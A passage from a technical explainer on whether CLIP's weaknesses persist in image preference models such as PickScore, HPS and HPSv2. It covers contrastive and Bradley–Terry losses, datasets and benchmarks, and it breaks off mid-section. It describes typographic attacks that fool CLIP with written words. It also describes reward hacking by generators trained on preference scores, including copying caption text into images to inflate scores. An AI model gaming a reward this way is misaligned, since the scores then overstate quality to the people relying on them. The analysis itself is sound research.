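# Which CLIP weaknesses survive in image preference models such as PickScore and HPS

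## CLIP and the preference models built from it

Image preference models are neural networks that take a text prompt and an image generated from it, and output a score meant to track how much people would like the image. The best-known open ones are HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023. Each is a version of CLIP trained further on records of people choosing between generated images. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 to measure how well an image matches a text.

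Words written inside a picture can sway CLIP's scores. CLIP also often misses which attribute belongs to which object, so a red cube beside a blue sphere scores much like a blue cube beside a red sphere. Preference models begin as copies of CLIP and may share these well-known weaknesses. Further training can fix a weakness, leave it unchanged or add others, so the preference models have to be tested directly.

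### How CLIP works

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) mapped both outputs into one shared space and scaled every vector to length one. The inner product of an image vector and a text vector then equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP returns only this number for the pair. Each image or caption gets a single vector, however much detail it contains, and the two encoders exchange no information before the inner product is computed.

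OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, the team searched for text containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. They first tried training a network to write each image's caption, but it learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, ignoring their order. Training the network to match whole captions to images instead was another four times more efficient.

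That last task is the contrastive one. Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs, write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, and fill in an $N \times N$ table of scaled cosines $s_{ij} = \alpha \, u_i \cdot v_j$, where $\alpha$ is a positive multiplier that the model learns along the way. The right answers lie on the diagonal. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

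The first term compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption $i$ with every image. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes this as classification in two directions with the two losses averaged. Training raises the cosines on the diagonal, where each image meets its own caption, and lowers the rest. Radford's team used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the full table has about 1.07 billion cells, of which only 32,768 are matching pairs.

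Small differences in cosine matter a lot in this field because they are multiplied by $\alpha$, which the OpenAI team capped at 100. At the cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's gets $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the probability, or 73% to 27% if there are only two captions.

"CLIP" refers to a training method more than a single model. The largest vision transformer in OpenAI's original series is ViT-L/14. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. The L stands for large, and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. OpenAI kept its training pairs private. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the code, on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. They also trained larger models, including ViT-H/14, often called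 CLIP-H, which most preference models now start from.

CLIP models trained with the same recipe can still behave differently. Cherti's team compared two ViT-L/14 models, OpenAI's and their own. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, OpenAI's scored 75.5% and theirs 75.2%. But OpenAI's ranked the right photograph for a caption among its top five results 61.1% of the time, compared with 71.1% for theirs. The team suspected that the training data caused this gap, because the other main difference was batch size, and changing that in control runs moved results by only 0.2 to 0.5%.

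### From fit to preference

An obvious use for CLIP's cosine is grading. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for grading machine-written captions, a job for which most older metrics needed human-written captions to compare against. For a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$ they defined

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 so that scores run from about 0 to 1, because the observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. In work on image generators, "CLIPScore" usually means the plain cosine, which ranks images the same way because multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change their order. The score usually detects wrong nouns. Given a true caption and a copy in which one noun phrase was replaced with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle",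 it ranked the true caption higher 87.2% of the time.

An image can match its prompt and still have a flaw such as a hand with seven fingers. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well CLIP's score for the match between image and prompt predicts which image people prefer. The data came from a Discord channel where a bot answered each prompt with up to four Stable Diffusion images and the user chose one to send back for refinement. On 5,000 such choices, random guessing picked the chosen image 26.1% of the time and CLIP ViT-L/14 picked it 32.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on choices of the same kind, the same network reached 43.5%, slightly above a human judge's 42.0%.

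The result was HPS, the first of the preference models built from CLIP. A preference model scores an image for a prompt and is trained on people's choices between images. The HPS score is 100 times the cosine between the image and prompt vectors. PickScore and HPSv2 also use two encoders and multiply one inner product by a constant. They differ from CLIP only in the values of their weights, which their makers adjusted so that the image people picked scores above the one they passed over.

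### The models and their data

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected preferences through a web application instead of scraping a chat. A user writes a prompt, gets two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. The team fine-tuned CLIP-H on these comparisons to make PickScore, which agreed with users 70.5% of the time, against 60.8% for the original CLIP-H and 56.8% for random guessing (which scores above 50% because of ties). Human experts agreed with users 68.0% of the time, so Kirstain's team describe PickScore as superhuman. That word overstates the result, because the experts were friends and colleagues of the team who had to judge images for strangers' prompts without knowing what the strangers had in mind.

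Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), 50 to rank images and seven to check the work. They wanted to remove two biases in earlier data. Nearly all the earlier images came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so they used nine generators and added real photographs. User prompts were also full of style words. In DiffusionDB, a large public collection of these prompts, about 15% contain the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a digital art website. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer such words.

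The paper's abstract describes that dataset as 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images, but the group sizes given later in the paper add up to 433,760 single images. The choices are also less independent than their number suggests, because the 645,090 in the training set come from 107,515 rankings of four images. Each ranking came from a single annotator and yields six pairs. The model's package page, PyPI's *HPS v2* (2023), lists a 2024 update, HPSv2.1, and describes its training data only as "higher quality datasets".

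The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) departs further from plain CLIP. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare each pair of images on aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality. They started from CLIP-H but added a cross-attention module, which matches vectors for individual image patches against vectors for individual words of the prompt. They trained this module from scratch on the preference data.

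ImageReward is a related preference model with a different backbone (the pretrained model that fine-tuning starts from). Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text model, because it did better than CLIP in their preliminary experiments.

| Model | Backbone | Who chose | Preference data | Accuracy: backbone → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Discord users | 25,205 choices, 98,807 images | 32.9% → 43.5% |
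| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | web-app users | 583,747 training comparisons | 60.8% → 70.5% |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | hired annotators | 798,090 comparisons, 433,760 images | 65.1% → 83.3% |
| HPSv2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | not stated | "higher quality datasets" | 65.1% → 84.1% |
| MPS | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 plus cross-attention | crowdsourced annotators | 918,315 pairs, 607,541 images | no clear baseline → 74.2% |
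| ImageReward | BLIP | trained annotators | 136,892 comparisons | 57.8% → 65.1% |

The accuracies in different rows are not comparable because the tests differed. HPS had to pick one image from up to four, PickScore's accuracy gives half points for ties, and each group tested on its own data, except that HPSv2.1 was tested on HPSv2's data. The accuracies before and after fine-tuning within a row are comparable, and fine-tuning made a real difference in every row with a baseline.

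### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a preference model is to generate many images and keep the one it scores highest. Kirstain's team made a hundred images for each of a hundred prompts, and human judges preferred the image PickScore scored highest to the one CLIP-H scored highest 71.3% of the time. A more aggressive method computes how the score would change with the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, shifts the noise slightly to raise the score, and generates the image again. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) tried both methods in *CARINOX* with ImageReward as the only score and found that the highest-scoring image could still lack an object the prompt asked for, such as a blue cellphone.

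Other work uses the scores to sort training data. The HPS paper used its score to divide generated images into preferred and non-preferred ones, added "Weird image." to the start of the non-preferred images' captions, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both groups. It then used "Weird image." as a negative prompt to steer generation away from such images.

Most readers of the technical literature probably meet these models in evaluations of image generators. HPSv2 came with a benchmark of 3,200 prompts in four styles, which grades a generator by its average score. Some evidence supports this practice. Kirstain and colleagues rated 45 generator configurations using 14,000 real user preferences, then rated them again using each model's predictions. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.790 with the users' ratings, compared with only 0.313 for CLIP-H's.

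The preference models of 2023 were still used in 2026 as rewards, which are scores that an image generator is trained or steered to maximise. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with HPSv2.1, PickScore and plain CLIP as rewards. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with PickScore and HPSv3, a newer reward built on a vision-language model.

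A flaw in the score also does more harm in training than in grading finished images, because a generator in training produces thousands of images and shifts towards whatever scores well, including images scored highly by mistake. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises in ways that do not make the images better to people. Liang and colleagues found that generators trained on preference rewards collapsed into recurring styles, colours and visual templates. The usual remedy, a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator, mostly delayed the problem. Once a penalised run reached the same reward as an unpenalised one, its images had much the same defects.

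### What would show inheritance

Ban and colleagues offer two reasons why PickScore mainly captures aesthetic appeal rather than close adherence to the prompt. The first is that the people who supplied the preference data could choose images for any reason. The second is that CLIP's two separate encoders have limited compositional reasoning. Both are plausible, but observing PickScore's failures isn't enough to distinguish a problem in the preference data from one in the CLIP backbone.

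Running the same test on the original backbone and on the model fine-tuned from it would distinguish inherited weaknesses from acquired ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing "dog" across 100 photographs of cats makes CLIP-H score the text "a dog" above "a cat" for 40 of them. If PickScore gets about 40 of the same photographs wrong, the weakness survived fine-tuning intact, and if it gets 15 wrong, fine-tuning reduced it. In both cases the weakness is inherited, meaning that it exists in the backbone and is still measurable after fine-tuning. If CLIP-H instead errs on two photographs and PickScore on 30, the bias is acquired, and the place to look for its cause is the preference data or the way the model was trained on them. A weakness measured only in the fine-tuned model could be either inherited or acquired.

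The comparison has to use the exact CLIP model that the preference model was fine-tuned from. Cherti et al. found that two ViT-L/14 models that differ mainly in their training data can score ten points apart on a retrieval test. PickScore was fine-tuned from an OpenCLIP model, so a weakness documented in OpenAI's CLIP is only indirect evidence about PickScore.

In the MPS paper, CLIPScore agreed with annotators 82.7% of the time on which of two images fits the prompt better, while PickScore agreed only 70.9% of the time. Preference training may well have made the model worse at matching images to prompts, which is what CLIP was for, but we can't confidently attribute all of the twelve-point gap to fine-tuning. The CLIP in that comparison scores 71.2% on HPSv2's test set, where Wu and colleagues report 65.1% for ViT-H/14 without fine-tuning, so either it is a different CLIP or the set-up differs.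 Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with the CLIP model it was fine-tuned from, using the same images, and noticed that PickScore often chose the prettier image, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less well. This also suggests that preference training weakened prompt matching, but they based the observation on looking through examples where the models disagreed and didn't report how often it happened.

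Comparing raw scores across models can also mislead, because fine-tuning can stretch the scale. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the average scores of the listed generators range from 23.55 to 27.86 under version 2 and from 14.51 to 31.34 under version 2.1, which is nearly four times the spread. A one-point drop after a change to an image therefore means much less in the newer version. Counting how often a model ranks the wrong image or caption first avoids this problem, as does dividing each drop by the spread of the model's own scores.

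Comparing MPS with CLIP-H requires one more control because MPS has a cross-attention module that CLIP-H lacks. A difference between the two could come from the new data or from the module. Zhang and colleagues trained PickScore's architecture on the MPS data with and without the module. Accuracy in judging fit to the prompt was 70.8% without it and 73.0% with it.

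## Why CLIP reads words in pictures and confuses who has which attribute

### Labels that outweigh objects

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) followed this up by examining single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder. A neuron is one number that the network computes from the picture. One neuron's value rises for photographs of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider". Many other neurons also respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing.

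This makes CLIP easy to fool. When the team laid the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, traces a similar mistake to a single neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs over a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows that CLIP also mistook an apple for an iPod when it was beside a handwritten note saying "iPod".

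Goh's team called these "typographic attacks". They see the neurons as a natural result of matching pictures to text. Captions are about topics, so the image encoder needs features for topics too, and a spider and the word "spider" belong to the same topic. This explains why one feature covers both, but not why CLIP learned to recognise writing in the first place.

### Captions that copy the text in the picture

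Lin, He and colleagues (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023) looked for that reason in LAION-2B, the public dataset used to train OpenCLIP models. They ran a text-recognition program over nearly two billion of its images and found writing in 54.6% of them. Of all caption words, 15.4% also appear in the picture with exactly the same spelling, or 30.5% if near matches count. The higher figure is probably fairer because the program misspells some of the words it finds. They call captions that repeat words from the picture "parrot captions". A typical one gives the title of a book whose cover is in the picture.

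CLIP's contrastive loss rewards the network for using anything in an image that helps pick the right caption out of a batch of 32,768. If the image shows a book, dozens of those captions may fit, but usually only one matches the title on the cover. A network that learns to read therefore gets a lower loss on a large part of its training data.

To test how much a trained model relies on writing in images, Lin and colleagues erased the text from LAION images, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and scored the results with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average cosine between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similar patches at random lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words. With CLIP's multiplier at its cap, the gap of 0.029 between the two erased versions corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 in favor of the randomly erased one. Some images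 scored higher without their text. Their text was unrelated to the caption, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, which shows that ordinary pictures can mislead CLIP without a deliberate attack.

These measurements show a correlation between the data and the model's behaviour. To test the cause, Lin's team trained new CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, keeping the training settings the same. A ViT-B trained on 12 million pairs scored 31.4% on ImageNet when the pairs were chosen at random, 37.0% when none of the images contained text, and 12.9% when all of them did. The models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a picture of a word on a blank background to the word itself.

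They then separated the effect of writing in the images from the effect of captions that copy it. One subset had three million images that all contained text but shared no words with their captions. A ViT-B trained on these scored 13.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the 13.1% from a random subset of that size. When every word of the caption also appeared in the picture, the score was 1.3%. This suggests that the captions that copy the text cause the harm, and that unrelated writing in images does little. However, raising the share of copied words did not steadily make the models better at reading, perhaps because captions with a high share of them tend to be short.

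Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) ran a similar test in *Less is More*, at a scale closer to that of the released CLIP models. They started with 1.1 billion image-text pairs and found text in about 40% of the images. They trained one ViT-B/16 on all the pairs and another on the 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no text, for the same number of steps. They then tested both models on the 50,000 ImageNet evaluation images, after writing on each image the name of a category that CLIP easily confuses with the right one. The model trained on everything classified 35.7% correctly, and the filtered model 68.8%. The filtered model scored 70.8% on the unaltered images, so the misleading words lowered its accuracy by only two points. This is the best evidence that the training data cause typographic sensitivity, because the architecture and the amount of training stayed fixed.

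Removing the text also makes a model worse at matching captions to images that need reading. In another of Lin's experiments, a BLIP model pretrained on images without text found the right picture for a caption 31.8% of the time on TextCaps, a dataset of such images, against 70.1% for one pretrained on images with text. A model that scores generated images needs some of this ability, since a user may ask for a shop sign with a particular name on it. The weakness is giving a picture that contains the word "dog" the same credit as a picture of a dog.

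### How often the written word wins

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurements for the preference models. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, for example a clock beside the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 objects and 206 words. Each photograph also has two edited versions. For the clean version, the team painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. For the synthetic version, they put the same word back on the note in a computer font. The object, lighting and background stay the same, so a difference in accuracy between the versions comes from the writing.

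The task is a choice between two labels, the object and the written word. Each label's text vector is an average over phrasings such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock". CLIP's answer counts as correct if the image's vector has a higher cosine with the object's vector than with the word's. Random guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means CLIP chooses the written word more often than the object.

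Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwriting and 36 points with typed words. The models behind HPS, PickScore and HPSv2 did worse than average:

| CLIP model | Clean | Handwritten word | Typed word | Preference models built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% | HPS |
| LAION-2B ViT-H/14 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 47.6% | PickScore, HPSv2, MPS |
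| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% | none of those above |
| CommonPool ViT-B/16, unfiltered data | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% | none of those above |
| CommonPool ViT-B/16, data filtered by CLIP score | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% | none of those above |

HPS was fine-tuned from a CLIP model that classifies 60% of the photographs by the handwritten word instead of the object, compared with 37% for the model used for PickScore and HPSv2. Both CLIP models are almost perfect on photographs without the handwriting, so these errors have little to do with difficulty recognising the objects.

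The average across all models understates the problem for a well-trained CLIP. Thirteen of the 99 models come from the smallest training runs, and their accuracy barely changes when a word appears, probably because they never learned to read. Several of them recognise only about three quarters of the objects even when no word is present. Among the stronger models, size makes little difference, and all of OpenAI's original models do badly. Larger sticky notes cause more errors. Smaller image patches generally go with lower accuracy, with exceptions such as the biggest LAION-2B model, ViT-bigG/14, which uses the same patch size as ViT-H/14 and gets 70.9% right.

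The last two rows of the table show how one CLIP can pass the weakness on to another. CommonPool is a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, and the OpenCLIP team trained the same architecture on different selections from it. With no filter, the model correctly identified 88.7% of the objects beside a handwritten word. When the training data was limited to pairs with a high cosine similarity under OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy dropped to 71.2%. This makes sense given Lin's erasing experiment. A CLIP that recognizes written words gives high scores to pictures that contain their own captions, so filtering by its scores leaves a larger share of such pictures, and the next model learns to recognize words from them.

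LAION-2B's makers applied such a filter, dropping image-caption pairs whose cosine similarity under OpenAI's CLIP was below 0.28. In Conceptual 12M, a web dataset assembled by fixed rules without CLIP, 37.1% of images contain text, but only 6.2% of caption words appear exactly in the picture, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. The datasets differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Still, PickScore's sensitivity to text in images seems to come partly from OpenAI's model, even though PickScore contains none of that model's weights.

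*Parrot Captions* and SCAM rank the model families differently, but they measure different things. *Parrot Captions* found that OpenCLIP responds more strongly to written words than OpenAI's CLIP does. The average cosine between a word and an image of the written word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. In SCAM, written words mislead the models trained on LAION-2B less often than they mislead OpenAI's. The *Parrot Captions* images show a word on a blank background, while SCAM's also contain a real object, so a model that reads well can still answer correctly if the object affects the scores more than the word does. SCAM is the better guide to errors in a preference model because it counts wrong choices instead of comparing raw cosines.

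### Copied captions and inflated scores

In SCAM, the written word contradicts the picture. But a generator trained or graded with a CLIP-type score can also raise that score by writing the prompt's own words into the image. Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, measured how large this effect can be. They compared systems that turn a caption into code for a scientific figure, and graded the figures with CLIPScore. AutomaTikZ v2 scored 15.8 (cosines times 100), while the main version of their own system, TikZero, scored 10.1. They suspected that AutomaTikZ v2 scored higher because its figures repeated more of the caption as visible text.

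To check, they replaced every visible letter in the figures with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". This turns the words into nonsense but leaves the layout and drawing unchanged. AutomaTikZ's score fell to 8.0 and TikZero's to 7.2, which cut AutomaTikZ's lead from 5.7 points to 0.8. A second version of TikZero, with 8.2, was now slightly ahead of AutomaTikZ. People who compared figures from AutomaTikZ and the main version of TikZero for fit to the caption also saw a smaller gap than the one in the original CLIPScores.

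A large drop in score on this test doesn't prove that a system is cheating. Human-made figures keep only 50.8% of their score when the letters are scrambled, because real diagrams have labels that often share words with the caption. Figures generated by GPT-4o keep 41.9%, which Belouadi and colleagues read as a possible sign of too much copying. Scientific figures also contain far more text than most generated pictures, so the effect on ordinary prompts may well be smaller.

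This test used SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. SigLIP models generally do better than CLIP models on SCAM, where the SigLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 architecture as several of the CLIP models gets 81.4% of the handwritten cases right. Even with this generally more robust type of encoder, copied text produced a clear but mostly spurious lead.

### Swapped captions and the bag of words

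CLIP's other weakness shows up when two captions use the same words in a different arrangement. Take a picture of a crouched cat next to an open door. "The crouched cat and the open door" describes it and "the open cat and the crouched door" doesn't, but CLIP often gives the second caption the higher score. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, compare this to a bag of words, an old way of representing a text by the words in it without their order. An extreme version would add up one vector per word:

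$$v(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{sphere}} = v(\text{blue cube, red sphere})$$

Both captions would have the same vector, and every image would score exactly the same with either.

Real CLIP models behave almost, but not exactly, like a bag of words. Yuksekgonul's team built 28,748 tests like the cat-and-door example from annotated photographs, and CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 63% on 23,937 tests that swap the two sides of a relation, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". When given an ordinary caption and four scrambled versions, it picked the original 46% of the time on one dataset and 59% on another, where a pure bag of words would score 20%. Part of this success may come from the captions alone, since "the open cat" is an odd phrase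 and a model can score it lower without using the picture. These figures are for ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the CLIP models behind the preference models. An earlier test, Winoground, covers more kinds of language but has only 400 cases, too few to measure each kind of error separately.

This confusion also comes from the loss, which penalises CLIP for matching a picture to a wrong caption only if that caption is in the batch. For the picture of the crouched cat and the open door, the batch contains thousands of captions about other things, and almost never one about an open cat and a crouched door. The model can therefore find the right caption from which words fit the picture, and it gains very little by also recording which adjective goes with which noun.

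Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with retrieval, the task of matching images with their captions, which is essentially what CLIP is trained to do. When they shuffled the words in every caption of two standard test sets, most of the models lost little accuracy. Accuracy also fell surprisingly little when they cut the images into nine squares and rearranged them. A model can therefore do well at its training task and on the usual benchmarks with hardly any information about word order or image layout.

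If the problem comes from a lack of similar wrong answers in training, adding them should help. The team fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on captioned photographs from COCO, giving each image a version of its own caption with words swapped as an extra wrong answer. They also added similar-looking images to each batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, and from 46% to 86% on picking the original caption from among four scrambled versions. Matching adjectives to the right nouns improved least, from 62% to 71%. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the problem if the data contain the right contrasts, but less so for attributes.

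### Where the binding gets lost

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP's vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, although the bag-of-words account suggests they don't. The paper used computer-generated scenes with two objects, where the right caption and the swapped one are equally plausible. But when CLIP compared images with captions in the usual way, it picked the right caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, close to guessing.

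They then tested each encoder separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property from a weighted sum of the entries in an encoder's output vector. CLIP stays frozen and the probes are simple, so they can only use information that is already in the vector and easy to extract. One probe might predict the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere. The team tested the probes on combinations of colour and object that were missing from the probes' training data, so memorising "cubes are red" wouldn't help. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for image vectors and 99% to 100% for text vectors.

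The stated chance level for these probes, 12% or 25% depending on the number of possible attributes, makes the result look stronger than it is. If a scene contains one red and one blue object, a probe that detects both colours but not which object has which can still get the cube's colour right half the time. The team's own control is a more informative baseline. Probes reached 66% for images and 85% for text on encoders trained to recognise all the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. CLIP's vectors score clearly higher than that for images, but by a smaller margin for text.

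A second experiment supports the result for images. The researchers generated scenes full of green spheres and red cubes and added one red sphere to half of them. The red sphere differs from the other objects only in its combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while comparing the same images with captions did no better than chance.

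How can both vectors contain the binding and the cosine miss it? Let $u$ be the image's vector, $v$ the vector of the right caption and $v'$ that of the swapped one. The difference between the two scores is

$$u \cdot v - u \cdot v' = u \cdot (v - v')$$

The text probes show that $v$ and $v'$ differ. But if their difference is at right angles to $u$, its dot product with $u$ is zero and the scores are equal, however clearly each vector records the binding. Koishigarina et al. found something close to this. The two encoders record the same attributes along different directions, with a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.20 between the directions used by the image probes and those used by the text probes.

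A single matrix can bring the image and text probe directions closer together. The team multiplied every text vector by a matrix $A$ before taking the inner product, giving the score $u \cdot Av$, and trained only $A$, using swapped captions as wrong answers. The share of right choices rose from 58% to 95% on one of the generated datasets and improved about as much on the other two. The cosine between the probe directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Since a matrix can't add information that the vectors lack, the vectors must already have encoded which attribute belongs to which object, at least for these simple scenes.

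The matrix helps less on real photographs. In the cat-and-door tests, it raised accuracy from 63% to only 69%, close to the 71% reached by fine-tuning the whole network with swapped captions. Poor alignment between the encoders therefore seems to explain nearly all the errors in clean two-object scenes, but a much smaller share in cluttered pictures with free-form captions. The probe results support this. As the number of objects in a scene grew, probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on image vectors but stayed above 80% on text vectors.

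Some of the trouble may thus lie in the image encoder. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) tested the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 pictures of simple shapes and found neurons that respond to several features, including one that is active for circles, squares and the colour pink. Features that share more neurons tend to have vectors that are closer together in the encoder's output and easier to mix up. They attribute binding errors to this overlap, but they call the correlation weak, and their error measure counts how often one feature is mistaken for another, such as a square for a circle, rather than how often a feature is assigned to the wrong object, such as the cube's colour to the sphere. The probing experiments are stronger evidence because they test binding directly, though the drop in crowded scenes is compatible with both explanations.

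## What preference fine-tuning can and cannot change

Which of CLIP's flaws fine-tuning corrects depends on what a preference model can learn from people's choices. The training loss and the images people had to choose between both limit this.

### One training step

A PickScore training example consists of a prompt, two images and the user's verdict. The text encoder turns the prompt into a vector $v$, the image encoder turns the images into $u_1$ and $u_2$, and each image gets a scaled cosine as its score, just as in CLIP:

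$$s_1 = \alpha \, u_1 \cdot v, \qquad s_2 = \alpha \, u_2 \cdot v$$

A softmax turns the two scores into predicted probabilities that the user picks each image:

$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}, \qquad \hat p_2 = 1 - \hat p_1$$

The second form shows that only the gap between the scores matters. The formula is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model for the results of paired comparisons.

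The user's verdict supplies the target probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. They are 1 and 0 if the user picked the first image, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. Kirstain and colleagues then minimise

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \left( \log p_i - \log \hat p_i \right)$$

For a clear choice, the loss is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the chosen image. For a tie, the loss is lowest when both images score the same, so training on ties pulls the two scores together.

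The size of the correction depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap. This derivative is $\hat p_1 - p_1$, the predicted preference minus the user's actual preference. If the model gave 88% to the image the user picked, the error is 0.12. If it gave 88% to the other image, the error is 0.88, and the correction to the weights is about seven times as large. The correction moves the chosen image's vector towards the prompt's vector and the rejected image's vector away from it. It also moves the prompt's vector towards whatever distinguishes the chosen image from the rejected one.

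HPSv2 uses the same loss on the pairs it gets from its rankings. For a preferred image $w$ and a rejected image $l$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}}$$

Pick-a-Pic has only 37,523 training prompts, with about 16 comparisons for each. PickScore's training gives a comparison less weight the more often its prompt occurs, while HPSv2's training does not use this weighting. The original HPS puts the chosen image and up to three rejected ones into a single softmax. ImageReward also trains on the gap between two images' scores for one prompt.

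### Short runs and frozen layers

These training runs are far smaller than CLIP's. Kirstain's team trained PickScore for 4,000 updates of 128 comparisons each. That is 512,000 comparisons, less than one pass through their data, while OpenCLIP's training set had 2.32 billion image-text pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 0.000003 over the first 500 updates and then fell steadily. The run took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, and the team didn't search for better settings. They checked accuracy on held-out examples every 100 updates and kept the best version. They mention no frozen layers, so presumably every weight in both encoders could change.

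For HPS, Wu and colleagues trained only the last 10 layers of the image encoder and the last 6 of the text encoder, and froze the earlier ones. They made one pass through 20,205 choices in batches of five, or about 4,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000017. They also replaced CLIP's random cropping with shrinking and padding, so that the model always received the whole image. ImageReward quickly overfitted, matching its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones, but Xu and colleagues improved its accuracy by freezing some of its layers.

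Freezing layers may do little to protect what the backbone already knows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's comparisons. It tested training only the last four layers, and also LoRA, which restricts training to a small correction on top of the original weights. Both methods kept slightly more of the model's ability to check attributes, positions and counts than full fine-tuning did, but predicted preferences less well. Neither came near the original model's visual ability. Earlier checkpoints were even worse at these checks, so overfitting from training too long can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-2B is a very different network from CLIP, but the result is at least a reason not to assume that limited fine-tuning leaves a model's other abilities intact.

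Frozen layers probably don't prevent a repair either. Koishigarina and colleagues fixed most of CLIP's binding errors in simple two-object scenes by applying one matrix to the text vectors, leaving both encoders frozen. HPS had far more trainable weights than that matrix. For such scenes, then, the number of trainable weights is unlikely to be the limit, and it matters more whether the training examples require correct binding.

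### The part of the score that cancels

The loss formula partly determines which changes the preference examples can encourage in the model. The argument below is deduced from that formula, so it shows which changes lower the loss and which don't affect it, but a particular training run may still have had side effects.

Any score for an image and a text can be split into three parts:

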